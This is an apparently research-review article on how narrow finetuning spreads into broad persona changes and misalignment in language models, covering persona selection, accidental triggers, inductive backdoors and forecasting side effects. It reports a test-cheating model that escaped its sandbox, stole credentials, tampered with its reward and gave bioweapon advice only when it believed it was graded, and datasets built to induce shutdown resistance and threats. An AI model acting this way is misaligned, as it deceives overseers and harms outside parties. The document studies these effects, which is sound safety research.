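These figures show how often a determined search succeeded, and users would encounter such failures far less often. But the failures don't depend on one exact wording. When Murray and colleagues reworded the best prompts 20 times each and sampled 100 answers to every version, most kinds of failure still occurred in tens of percent of answers. Some failures were absurd, such as Haiku 4.5 denying that 5 + 8 = 13 and then giving 5 + 8 = 13 as the correct answer.

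For most of these models, only the developers can look for the cause. Tülu 3 is an exception because the research institute Ai2 published all of its training data. The model tends to answer formally worded requests with code because 85% of the roughly 2,000 uses of "elucidate" in that data come from one coding dataset. The data also contains about 250 questions like "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", with answers that reject the premise. The finished model rejects the premise of such questions even when it is true. For example, it denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

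Murray and colleagues confirmed this cause by retraining. The model denied fewer true facts when the training data had fewer false-premise questions or included added questions with true premises. The question format had become a trigger because the original data lacked true-premise questions to provide contrast. Later reinforcement learning does not necessarily remove such triggers. Tülu 3 had learned to link mathematical notation with calls to a software tool it does not have, and this link survived reinforcement learning on maths problems.

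### The goblins

The goblin habit in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues copies a real case. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. One of the personalities users could choose, "Nerdy", accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. That works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

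The cause was a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, it tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words. The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but as training went on, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt as with it.

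When mentions grow proportionally like this, measuring narrowness as a difference can mislead. If mentions double from 10 to 20 per thousand answers under the prompt and from 0.1 to 0.2 elsewhere, the difference doubles from 9.9 to 19.8, so the habit is rated as narrower even though it has also become more common elsewhere.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and mentions rose again in that model even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. Its supervised finetuning data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's explanation is that a model learns a habit under one prompt, some of its answers become training data for later models, and those models learn the habit without the prompt.

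Experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prompt alone would not have caused this spread. They used the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt for their playful mentor, and after supervised training on goblins, the behaviour appeared almost only with that prompt. Reinforcement learning may generalize differently. A released model has also had far more training under generic prompts, which made later habits spread in their two-stage experiments. Whatever the reason, the habit in GPT-5.5 continued without the cue that produced it.

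### A model that misbehaves when graded

In a more serious case, the cue is hard to describe. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained Hacker Opus, the version of Claude that learned to cheat on tests, in 80 production environments. In later simulated hacking tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. In one test, it continued after describing the target as real. It also tampered with its own reward function and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. Before this training, the model never made unauthorized attacks.

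When no grader was apparent and misbehaving would earn no reward, the model appeared aligned. Qi and colleagues found no signs that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the task. Their announcement gives no rates for the two conditions. Astral Codex Ten reports that the model refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, but that Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader visible.

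This may happen because the grader is a cue, like the Python template, that brings out a different persona. Or the model may always have the same goal, a high score, and harmful actions may help it reach that goal only when it is being graded. OpenAI's definition of reward-seeking is closer to the second explanation, since it describes behaviour that depends on what the model believes its grader rewards. Hacker Opus's written reasoning also favours the second explanation, because the model expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader while misbehaving.

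Astral Codex Ten also discusses a proposal by the writer Nostalgebraist to explain why only some learned behaviour spreads. In this proposal, reflexes that need no planning, such as a clickbait style, carry over from graded tasks to everything else, while plans aimed at a goal appear only where they serve that goal. The goblins and Hacker Opus fit this division, but two cases are weak support for it, and the proposal comes from everyday use of two models rather than an experiment.

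### Accidental conditions and the 1984 case

The sea, the word "elucidate" and the presence of a grader became triggers without anyone choosing them, unlike the trigger of a deliberate backdoor. The difference is in intent rather than in the model, and an attacker who had read these papers could produce the same conditions on purpose. These conditions also cause the same problems as an inductive backdoor: the training data doesn't specify exactly where each condition ends, the model fills in the rest partly from associations it learned in pretraining, and tests with generic questions find little or nothing wrong.

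The more important difference is how the model gets from the training data to the new prompt. In most of these accidents, it is enough that the two are similar or related. A fishing trip is related to fish, workplace questions resemble questions about breeding, and changes trained on a prompt close to the default persona also affect other prompts. On all of these accounts, a prompt that resembles the training prompts should bring out the trained behaviour, or a more extreme version of it.

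If the model's behavior depended only on how similar a prompt was to its training prompts, the 1984 prompt should have produced a protector, since it differs from the prompts in the Terminator training data by little more than a number. The model acted as a killer instead, which the character's history can explain.

Of the accidental cases, Hacker Opus comes closest to this. If it always pursues a high score, its good conduct in ordinary chat and its attacks in graded tests follow from the same goal, just as the Terminator's two missions belong to one character. A tester who knew that goal could guess where the model would misbehave, but one who knew only the wording of the training tasks would have trouble predicting it. Similarly, someone who had seen the first film and been told that a model was playing the Terminator could guess when that model would misbehave.

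## Why training selects a persona instead of a narrow habit

Finetuning on outdated bird names gave GPT-4.1 a 19th-century outlook, but the model could have fitted the same examples by learning just the old names. The loss covers only the questions about birds, so it does not favour either outcome. Something outside the finetuning data favours the broader change, and researchers disagree about what it is.

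### Training as evidence about a character

Marks and colleagues suggest asking about each training example, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" In their persona selection model, pretraining gives a language model a distribution over the characters that the Assistant might be. Each training example then adds weight to the characters who would probably give that answer and takes weight from the others. This is Bayes' rule:

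```
new weight of c = old weight of c × p(y | c, x) / total
```

Here c is a character, and the total is the sum of the same product over all characters, so the new weights add up to 1.

The table uses invented numbers to apply the rule to the bird names. In it, an ordinary modern assistant gives an outdated name 1% of the time, and each of the other two characters does so 90% of the time.

| Character | Before training | After 1 example | After 2 examples | After 3 examples |
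|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern assistant | 98.9% | 50.0% | 1.1% | 0.01% |
| 19th-century speaker | 1.0% | 45.5% | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| Modern assistant who uses old names for birds only | 0.1% | 4.5% | 9.0% | 9.1% |

Three examples nearly rule out the ordinary modern assistant. The 19th-century speaker and the assistant with the bird habit fit the data equally well, so more bird names don't change the 10 to 1 odds in favor of the speaker. Those odds come entirely from the starting weights, known as the prior. If these two starting weights had been swapped, the model would almost certainly have become a modern assistant with an odd habit.

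The prior is plausibly higher for the 19th-century speaker because pretraining text contains many writers from that century and very few modern ones with such a habit. The character need not match the source of the data exactly. Marks and colleagues mention that the finetuned model said the United States had 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. Audubon's book dates from 1838, when there were 26. In that answer, at least, the persona reflected a general idea of the 19th century.

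Suppose the data also included a question on another subject, such as the number of states, with the answer 50. The 19th-century speaker would give that answer 1% of the time, and the assistant with the bird habit 95% of the time. The odds would shift from 10 to 1 in favour of the 19th-century speaker to 9.5 to 1 in favour of the assistant. Similarly, contrast data such as the ordinary answers in the Hitler dataset rules out a character who is Hitler in every conversation, and leaves one who is Hitler only when the format appears.

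The rule also explains why giving an innocent reason for wanting insecure code prevented general misalignment. Malicious and honest programmers would both supply vulnerabilities that a teacher had asked for, so the answer is little evidence of which kind of programmer wrote it.

Some answers are stronger evidence of character than others. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou et al., 2026) compared two kinds of training data on subjects such as health and car maintenance: answers a model wrote while playing an evil character, and advice that was merely incorrect. The evil answers produced far more misalignment in both models tested. The incorrect advice produced almost none on a strict measure that counts only clear malice or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. Bayes' rule would lead us to expect this difference, because an ignorant speaker could give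 bad advice as easily as a malicious one. However, the evil answers displayed the character openly, so this generalization was less surprising than one from bird names.

Homeopathic learning fits the rule less well. Mixing in modern bird names for other users strengthened the persona that Qwen3-8B showed to users named Michael, although modern names are no evidence for a 19th-century speaker. Clarke and colleagues' regression accounts for this better because it includes a penalty for changing the network.

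### What sets the prior

Marks and colleagues argue that training would work through characters because adjusting one is a simple way to fit the data. A pretrained model can already simulate many people with different goals, and in nearly all the examples used to train an assistant, a helpful person could have spoken the assistant's lines. Marks and colleagues also argue that deep learning probably tends to reuse existing mechanisms, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different animals. This argument is looser than the claim that finetuning is simply Bayesian updating, which they consider somewhat too strong for the evidence.

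According to this argument, the prior depends partly on what training can easily change, and so on the training method. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* cites Soligo and colleagues (2026), who argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment on a single task. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* reports that the choice of which layers to train can make the narrow outcome more likely. In its experiment, models were trained on unsafe advice while only three consecutive layers were updated. Models whose last three layers were updated generally gave less unsafe advice on other subjects than models whose first three were updated, even when both gave unsafe advice on the training subject at the same rate. If the pretraining text alone determined the odds of learning a persona rather than a narrow habit, the choice of layers should not have mattered.

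The choice of which layers to update made little difference for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. Models that learned to flatter users on legal questions flattered them about as much on finance or sport. So how far a behaviour spreads depends on the behaviour as well as the method. Sycophancy is closer to a general way of treating users, while unsafe advice can be limited to particular subjects.

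### Selecting among existing policies

Bayes' rule describes how the weights of characters should change. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, studied how they do change in models whose characters the experimenters had written themselves. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each answer to each prompt, and a conditional policy behaves differently on different kinds of prompt. A model that mixes N of them answers with probability

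```
π(y | x) = w_1 π_1(y | x) + w_2 π_2(y | x) + ... + w_N π_N(y | x)
```

This has the same form as the weighted sum over characters in the 1984 case. Barzdukas and colleagues propose that further training may change only the weights w and leave the policies unchanged.

In the simplest demonstration, the prompts were multiple-choice questions with the label A or B in front. One character, Alice, answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and another, Bob, does the reverse. The experimenters finetuned Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters on 1,500 transcripts, half from each character, until it answered as Alice or Bob with about equal probability. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to questions labelled A. The model then answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B, on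 the same questions. Training on label B instead made the model answer as Bob and had the opposite effect on accuracy.

The model still had the knowledge it needed to answer under label B, because it kept answering the same questions under label A. Barzdukas and colleagues saw the same pattern in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The pattern was weaker when the characters had no names and differed only in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese.

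An extended version of the design showed two kinds of failure. One depends on which tasks the training covers. In this case there were six labels and 20 policies, each of which answered under three labels and refused under the other three. Training on A, D and F selected the one policy that answers under exactly those labels. Accuracy reached about 60% under A, D and F and dropped to zero under B, C and E.

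The other failure concerns time. The labels were years from 2024 to 2027, and each of three policies was to answer questions up to a cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refuse later ones. At first the model mostly followed the 2024 policy. After reinforcement learning on questions from 2025, it followed the 2025 policy 81% of the time, and after further training on 2026 it followed the 2026 policy 96% of the time. Each round fixed the model's answers for the year it covered, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero because all three policies called for refusing questions from that year.

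In the 1984 case, two such policies would be the film's Terminator and a robot that protects people in every year. As with the questions from 2027, more examples from the years already covered would not correct the behaviour in 1984, but examples of the robot protecting people in 1984 would, because they would not fit the film character.

When several policies fit the training data equally well, the starting weights also matter in reward training, perhaps more than under Bayes' rule. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model with fixed policies, reward training drives to zero the weight of every policy that earns less than the highest reward. Among policies that share the highest reward, any initial advantage grows, whereas under Bayes' rule the 19th-century speaker's 10-to-1 advantage would have stayed the same.

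These experiments show what can happen to a model that is already a mixture, but the experimenters had to build the mixture first. It is unknown whether a pretrained model stores a film character as a unit that training can strengthen or weaken. The Terminator training used supervised finetuning, which might change a policy as well as select it.

There is some evidence that harmful finetuning does more than select a persona. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked models to play 100 different personas and rate 30 items from a questionnaire about moral values, ten times each. If finetuning changed only which character the Assistant is, it should have little effect on a model's answers when it is told to play someone else. But GPT-4o gave ratings at the extreme ends of the scale 19% of the time before finetuning, 48% after training on secure code,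 and 73% after training on insecure code. Repeated answers by the same persona also became less consistent. Across four model families, their measure of consistency fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code, so most of the loss comes from finetuning of any kind and a smaller part from the harmful content. Costa and Vicente conclude that harmful training makes a model worse at playing distinct characters, in addition to changing which one it plays.

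### Distance from the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that the effects of finetuning depend strongly on how closely a prompt resembles the training data, and that they could predict where misalignment would be worst from a measurement made before finetuning. If training gave the Assistant a new character for every conversation, that resemblance should matter little.

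They used 12 combinations of a model and a harmful dataset. The datasets contained insecure code or bad medical, financial or sports advice, and the models had between 14 and 32 billion parameters. As test prompts, they took 822 real user requests that a malicious assistant could answer harmfully. They passed each request through the model before finetuning and recorded its activations in a middle layer at the last token of the prompt. The distance of a request from the training data is

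```
distance(x) = 1 − cos( activation for x, average activation for the training prompts )
```

GPT-5.4 scored each of the finetuned models' answers from 0 (benign) to 100 (clearly evil). The experimenters sorted the requests by distance, put them in groups of up to 20 and compared each group's average distance with its average score. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 over the 12 combinations, where −1 would mean that the score fell with every increase in distance. It was −0.07 for the same models without harmful finetuning, so the closest requests were not simply the ones that invite bad answers from any model.

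Averaging within groups makes a correlation look stronger than it would be for single requests, and the experimenters reported the layer where it was strongest, although many other layers gave similar results. A more serious concern is that some prompts leave more room for an evil answer than others, as a request for a poem does compared with a request for a translation. For the three advice datasets, open-ended requests also tended to be closer to the training data, so openness could explain part of the correlation. The exception was insecure code, where openness and distance had no strong relationship, yet the evil scores still fell with distance.

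Insecure code also affected the models' activations differently than the advice datasets did. Earlier work had found that models trained on different harmful datasets acquire nearly the same "misalignment direction" in their activations. Li and colleagues confirmed this for advice. In OLMo 3.1 with 32 billion parameters, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical), but the similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04, close to zero. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%.

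The form of the data matters too. When Li and colleagues kept a dataset's content but changed its format, for instance by turning medical advice into functions for the model to complete, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found a similar sensitivity to answer length. A few good examples at first seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the lengths were matched, the models could again cycle repeatedly between misalignment and recovery. Both results are hard to explain if training data matters only for what it implies about the speaker's character.

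Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona. To test this, they told four of the models to be evil in the system prompt. Distance and evil scores then had an average correlation of only −0.08, compared with −0.75 for the versions finetuned on insecure code. But the correlations for the prompted models ranged from −0.66 in OLMo to +0.69 in Gemma. In OLMo, the correlation was as strong with the evil prompt as with finetuning (−0.65).

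The comparison also doesn't show whether finetuning taught the model a persona. An instruction to be evil is present in every conversation, so its effect has little reason to fade. A finetuned model has to infer from the prompt which persona applies. In Marks and colleagues' account, the context of a conversation continues to shift the weight given to each persona after training, so they don't assume the same one always applies. Distance could then measure how strongly a prompt evokes the setting in which the model learned the persona.

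The distance result therefore rules out the simplest persona account, in which one new character applies equally everywhere, and complements the more careful version. Distance helps to predict how strongly a trained trait will appear, but not which other traits will come with it. It doesn't explain why a model trained on old bird names says there are 38 states, or why a model trained on protective goals has murderous ones in one particular year. This distance also differs from the one in the Persona Hierarchy Model, which is measured from the training prompt to the default persona, not to later prompts.

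Small changes in wording are a problem for both accounts. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of the eight standard questions, which left their meaning almost unchanged. In four finetuned models, the average evil score for the same question varied by 51.5 to 74.1 points depending on the tokens. Distance hardly predicted this variation, and a stable character should not depend on meaningless tokens. The variation was not random, though, because a direction they fitted to the finetuned models' own evil scores predicted it better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75 in the three models they tested.

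### Traits that exist before finetuning

If training selects a character, the model must be able to represent that character before finetuning begins. Researchers look for such representations by computing persona vectors. To find the vector for a trait, they average a model's activations while it writes text that shows the trait, then subtract the average for text that shows the opposite. Adding this vector to the model's activations should make its answers show the trait.

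In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in 17 versions of OLMo-3-7B saved during pretraining. Base models do not follow system prompts, so they described a character called Alex who "operates with intent to cause harm" and had the model continue a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbour's wallet. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have formed earlier, since the method needs a model that can already write coherent text.

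The traits developed at different speeds. The evil vector reached nearly its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the humorous one was still weak at the end of pretraining. The directions also kept changing, and the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. Even so, vectors from very early in pretraining could steer the finished chat model. Later training to prefer harmless answers reduced the effect of the evil vector without removing it. The main findings also held in a second model, Apertus-8B, starting from its earliest available version, 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

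This supports the claim that developers adjust an assistant's character using traits the model already has from pretraining. However, evil and humorous are single traits, while the Terminator is a character with a history and with goals that depend on the year. Moskvoretskii and colleagues leave open whether whole characters form the same way.

Vectors that exist before finetuning may still play no part in what finetuning does. Vetter and colleagues partly address this doubt. They found features in misaligned models that finetuning had strengthened, and steering with some of these features caused misalignment. Only about 20% of the features they selected by meaning had this effect, but randomly chosen features that finetuning had also shifted almost never did, and the difference is unlikely to be chance.

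These features do not amount to one evil character. In Google's Gemma 2, one produced declarations of world domination, another produced strict rules about how men and women should behave, and a third produced calls for mass mobilization. This fits the idea that a dataset can raise the weight of several bad characters at once, which may be why finetuning on insecure code and on medical advice produces different directions in the model. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found another inconsistency when they finetuned one model on six harmful datasets. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, while others behaved just as harmfully but described themselves as aligned. A single evil character that described itself honestly would not produce both results, though a deceitful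 one might.

The persona account may also explain why human-written text did not reliably cause misalignment in Vetter and colleagues' experiments, even though they chose web documents that activate the harmful features, including stories about villains and domination. Unlike an answer in a chat, a story about a villain is evidence about the villain rather than the Assistant. Questions and answers that a model had written from the same material did cause misalignment, but perhaps only because models learn more easily from text written by other models.

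### Observations that would separate the accounts

The explanations predict the same behavior for many prompts, because when a prompt is close to the training data, the learned character would usually act as it did in training. Experiments can distinguish the explanations by using prompts where this is not true, or by changing the information the model has about the character.

| Test | If training selects a character | If only distance from the data matters |
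|---|---|---|
| A prompt very close to the training data, where the character would act differently | The behaviour changes to match the character | The trained behaviour appears |
| A prompt far from the training data, on which the character has known views | The character's views appear | Little changes |
| The same finetuning after pretraining on text that lacks the character | The model learns only the narrow habit | The behaviour spreads as before |

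The 1984 prompt is an example of the first test and supports the character explanation, though no one has published a measurement of how close it was to the training prompts in the model's activations. Experimenters could measure this distance for prompts set in many different years before finetuning, then check whether the model's hostility follows the distance or the plot of the films. The second test has produced mixed results. The bird-name model gave 19th-century answers on unrelated subjects, but evil scores fell with distance in all 12 combinations that Li and colleagues tested. The reported Talkie finding, that only training data from the right period produced misalignment, comes closest to the third test.

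Finetuning could change only which character speaks, or also what the model treats as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* with a truth probe, a simple classifier that reads from a model's activations whether the model represents a statement as true. They set the scale so that false statements average 0 and true ones 1, then finetuned Llama 3.3 70B to play 15 historical characters, using 300 answers for each. The model played the characters convincingly, but the scores of statements they would have believed, such as that the aether transmits light, rose by only 0.05. When a user questioned one of these statements, the model defended it 14.2% of the time.

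In a version of the same model with emergent misalignment, by contrast, false statements that denied or praised historical atrocities moved 0.28 towards true, and the model defended its false statements 56% of the time. That is hard to explain if training only selects among fixed policies. But the comparison is not exact, because the historical models also had a system prompt that told them whom to play, and the two sets of statements were about different subjects.

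Nobody has reported using such a probe on the bird-name model. If the probe still classified "The United States has 38 states" as false while the model asserted it, the model would be role-playing, as the historical models mostly were. If the probe classified it as true, finetuning on bird names would have changed what the model represents as true as well as how it writes. That result would still need careful interpretation, because Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may partly detect how likely a statement is to appear in text.

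## How reliable and how predictable the effect is

The same finetuning data can change one model's character without changing another's. Finetuning on outdated bird names gave GPT-4.1 a 19th-century persona but had no significant effect on Qwen3-8B. An attacker trying to plant a persona, or a developer trying to avoid one, would therefore need to know how often the effect recurs and whether anyone can predict it by reading the data.

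### Models that respond and models that don't

Model size explains part of the difference. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compares 12 models after finetuning on code and on medical data. Models with more than 200 billion parameters consistently became misaligned, and those with fewer than 70 billion did not. The correlation between model size and the strength of the effect was 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medical data. Betley and colleagues saw the same trend in OpenAI's models, where finetuning on insecure code affected GPT-4.1 more than GPT-4o and hardly affected GPT-4o-mini.

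Some models also seem more susceptible than others, whatever the subject of the finetuning. On TruthfulQA, six of the 12 models became less truthful after both kinds of finetuning, four after neither, and two after only one. With so few models, chance alone would produce a pattern this strong about 7% of the time.

Small models can also become misaligned. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports misaligned answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters, finetuned on different data. But a developer who tests a dataset on a small model could miss an effect that appears in a large one.

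Even a single model can respond differently to the same finetuning at different stages of its pretraining. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) took saved versions of a model from many points in pretraining and finetuned each on the same insecure code. Some versions became more likely to choose misaligned answers and others slightly less likely, and the direction changed repeatedly during pretraining. Results also fluctuated on tasks like Treutlein and colleagues' hidden cities and functions. The researchers conjecture that the representations behind these generalizations can suddenly break and recover.

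An inductive backdoor needs the same kind of inference, so it may work in one version of a model and fail in the next. A single experiment is therefore weak evidence that the effect is general if it succeeds, or that the effect is not real if it fails.

### Mass-produced datasets

Most known cases of narrow-to-broad generalization were found by accident or by following a researcher's hunch, so we can't infer much from them about how common the effect is. Ye and colleagues searched systematically for data that reads naturally but has an effect its readers would not expect.

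One of their four methods imitates evolution. It starts with short descriptions of possible datasets, some on ordinary subjects and some that a language model wrote to bring out the target behaviour. A model turns each description into about 150 prompts and answers, and the experimenters finetune Qwen3-1.7B on them. The best descriptions survive, and a model makes small edits to them to produce the next generation. The score that decides survival combines E, the measure of how often the finetuned model shows the behaviour, with b, a rating by judge models of how natural and surprising the data is:

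```
fitness = (average b)^0.8 × (average E)^0.2
```

Doubling b raises fitness by 74%, while doubling E raises it by only 15%. The search therefore favours subtle data over strong data, which helps explain why the finetuned models' scores are often modest.

Another method uses reinforcement learning to train a model that rewrites real training examples. The reward for each example depends on how far one training step on it would push the target model towards reference answers that show the behaviour. The remaining two methods come from work on subliminal learning and use a teacher model with the trait. In one, the teacher writes short answers and a filter deletes any that hint at the trait. In the other, the experimenters keep the examples in an existing dataset that become most likely when the teacher has the trait.

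Together the methods produced 9,119 candidate datasets. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no part in the search, then graded the finetuned models' answers again, and 6,575 datasets still raised the target behaviour above its starting rate. There are at least 517 datasets for each of the eight behaviours, which include resisting shutdown, threatening the user, acting distressed and adopting the 19th-century persona. The examples in one dataset are everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model finetuned on them responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

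The second grading uses answers from the same finetuned model, so it guards against a lenient judge but not against a lucky training run. Training other models on the data is a better test. Of the 6,575 datasets, 72% raised the behaviour in all five other models, and 82% raised it in Qwen3-14B, which is eight times the size of the model used in the search. All of these datasets had already worked once, so the figures do not show how often ordinary data has side effects.

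Datasets with surprising effects carried over to other models less well. Ye and colleagues asked three versions of GPT-5.6 to pick each dataset's effect from a list. Of the datasets that all three guessed correctly, 84% worked in all five other models, compared with 53% of those that all three got wrong. The surprising effects may depend on quirks of one model, or some may have been flukes, which would be both hard to guess and hard to reproduce. An attacker who uses a surprising effect so that no reviewer would question the dataset is therefore less likely to get that effect in other models.

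### Repeating the same training

Some datasets did not reproduce their side effect when Ye and colleagues finetuned on them a second time. They note that Betley and colleagues saw similar instability in the December 2025 experiments.

Differences between training runs can be very large. Dubiński and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4.1 on the Hitler dataset with an inoculation prompt, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. Asked for their name in the special format, under the system prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies never answered Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. The inoculation prompt had largely suppressed the persona when there was no system prompt, so the copies differed only when a cue was present.

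A thousand answers from one finetuned model give its rate of showing the persona to within about three percentage points, but another copy trained on the same data could be 90 points away. Sampling more answers from the first model would not reveal that difference. If a paper reports a conditional persona's rate from only one training run, the rate for the dataset remains unknown.

### What the judges count

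Some of the disagreement between studies comes from the grading. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that Qwen3-4B, finetuned on several ordinary, harmless datasets, counted as emergently misaligned under the usual method. Reading the answers showed that the method had counted several types that did not reflect the broad change the term describes. The paper concludes that the usual method overstates the original effect, but does not claim that the effect is an artefact.

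Li and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5.4, against human scores for 200 answers. The rank correlation was 0.60, about the same as the agreement between GPT-5.4 and two other AI judges on 1,000 answers. They take this as evidence that the judge is reliable. The judge is probably good enough for comparing averages over groups of answers, as they did, but less so for deciding whether a rate of 2% or 3% is real, since a few wrongly scored answers could produce the whole rate.

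A judge can also mistake a general side effect of finetuning for a specific trait. Of 64 datasets sampled from Ye and colleagues' collection, 67% made the model more likely to show resistance to shutdown, including many that the search had optimized for something else. They believe the original model tended to answer questions about shutdown with disclaimers or stock refusals, and that finetuning on almost anything made it more willing to engage.

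### Guessing the side effect from the data

Ye and colleagues used the same 64 datasets to test whether people can predict the effects. They recruited 25 machine learning researchers and excluded four who failed an attention check. The remaining 21 each read nine datasets, including the one used as the attention check, and guessed which of the eight behaviours each dataset would cause. They first saw ten examples from a dataset and could open all 150.

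| | Named any behaviour that the dataset causes | Named the behaviour that the search had targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 50% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

A random guess is right half of the time in the first column because most of the datasets cause several of the eight behaviours. Ye and colleagues adopted this more generous scoring after the study, when they discovered the overlap. It favours anyone who guesses a common behaviour. When GPT-5.6 Sol missed the target behaviour, it usually answered that the finetuned model would resist shutdown, and most of its other correct answers came from this. Someone who gave that answer for every dataset would have been right about two thirds of the time, slightly more often than the researchers. The second column is therefore the better comparison, and GPT-5.6 Sol was well ahead there too. But larger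 models did not always do better than smaller ones.

The same model did no better than chance in a different test. For *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 5,000 forecasting questions about 17 models, 32 finetuning datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. Each question asks whether finetuning a given model on a given dataset would increase one kind of failure. To find the answers, they finetuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions per kind of failure, each with one misaligned option. The answer was "yes" only if the increase was statistically significant and larger than the drift caused by harmless finetuning data.

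GPT-5.6 Sol was 48.8% accurate on a set of questions where half of the answers were "yes". Chen and colleagues also report AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen "yes" case than to a randomly chosen "no" case, where 0.5 is chance. The 17 frontier models they tested scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models asked to forecast the effects of finetuning on themselves scored 0.45.

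The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. The readers in Ye and colleagues' study knew that every dataset had a side effect and had to identify it. Chen and colleagues' forecasters had to predict whether a particular failure would appear at all, and in about 78% of the test cases it did not. A developer about to finetune a model faces the forecasters' task, because they don't know in advance whether there will be a side effect.

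Chen and colleagues did much better with a forecaster built for the purpose. A language model, GPT-5, samples the dataset and writes a short report on anything in it that might corrupt a model. A second step scores how coherently the data pushes towards each kind of failure. A simple statistical model (a logistic regression) then combines four numbers:

- how often this kind of failure appeared after other finetuning runs
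- the coherence score for this failure
- the highest coherence score for any failure
- how often the model already chose the misaligned option before finetuning

The forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.80 when both the model and the dataset were absent from its training. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, was 0.134. Always predicting 22%, the share of test cases where the failure appeared, would score about 0.17, so the improvement is moderate. Forecasts based on how weaker models behaved after finetuning on the same data were less accurate, another sign that effects do not transfer consistently between models.

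The regression relies almost entirely on one of the four numbers, the highest coherence score for any failure. It mostly detects data that is corrupt in general, such as deceptive advice or sabotaged code, which tends to raise many kinds of failure at once. GPT-5 would find little to report in a list of old bird names or the protective goals of a film robot.

### From one subject to another

A developer may be able to estimate how a finetuned model will behave on other subjects by testing it on the training subject. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* finetuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice, or to flatter the user, on one subject. It varied the amount of data, the length of training, the learning rate and other settings, then measured how often each finetuned model showed the trait on the training subject (p_in) and on another subject (p_out).

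The two rates are related by a straight line after a transformation called the probit. The probit of a rate p, written Φ⁻¹(p), is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. It is 0 for a rate of 50%, about 1.28 for 90% and about −1.28 for 10%. The relation is

```
Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(p_in)
```

where the intercept α and the slope β depend on the pair of subjects. The transformation is useful because rates cannot go below 0 or above 100%, and a straight line through the raw percentages could. The table shows what the formula implies for an invented intercept of −0.8 and two invented slopes.

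| Rate on the training subject | Rate on the other subject, slope 0.6 | Rate on the other subject, slope 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 15% |
| 50% | 21% | 21% |
| 90% | 49% | 29% |
| 98% | 67% | 35% |

In the main experiments, for each of 14 pairs of subjects, a single line fitted the results of all five models well (R², the share of the variation that the line explains, was at least 0.9). Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) mostly moved a model along the line. So a developer cannot use these settings to stop a trait from spreading without also weakening it on its training subject. Training only the last few layers, however, lowered the slope for unsafe advice.

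The line is less reliable for a model it was not fitted to. When fitted to four models and used to predict the fifth, it had a median R² of 0.94 for flattery but 0.67 for unsafe advice. Some models also have different slopes. After training on unsafe advice about extreme sports, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16 for medical questions, while the other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. Predictions of unsafe advice in a new model could therefore be badly wrong.

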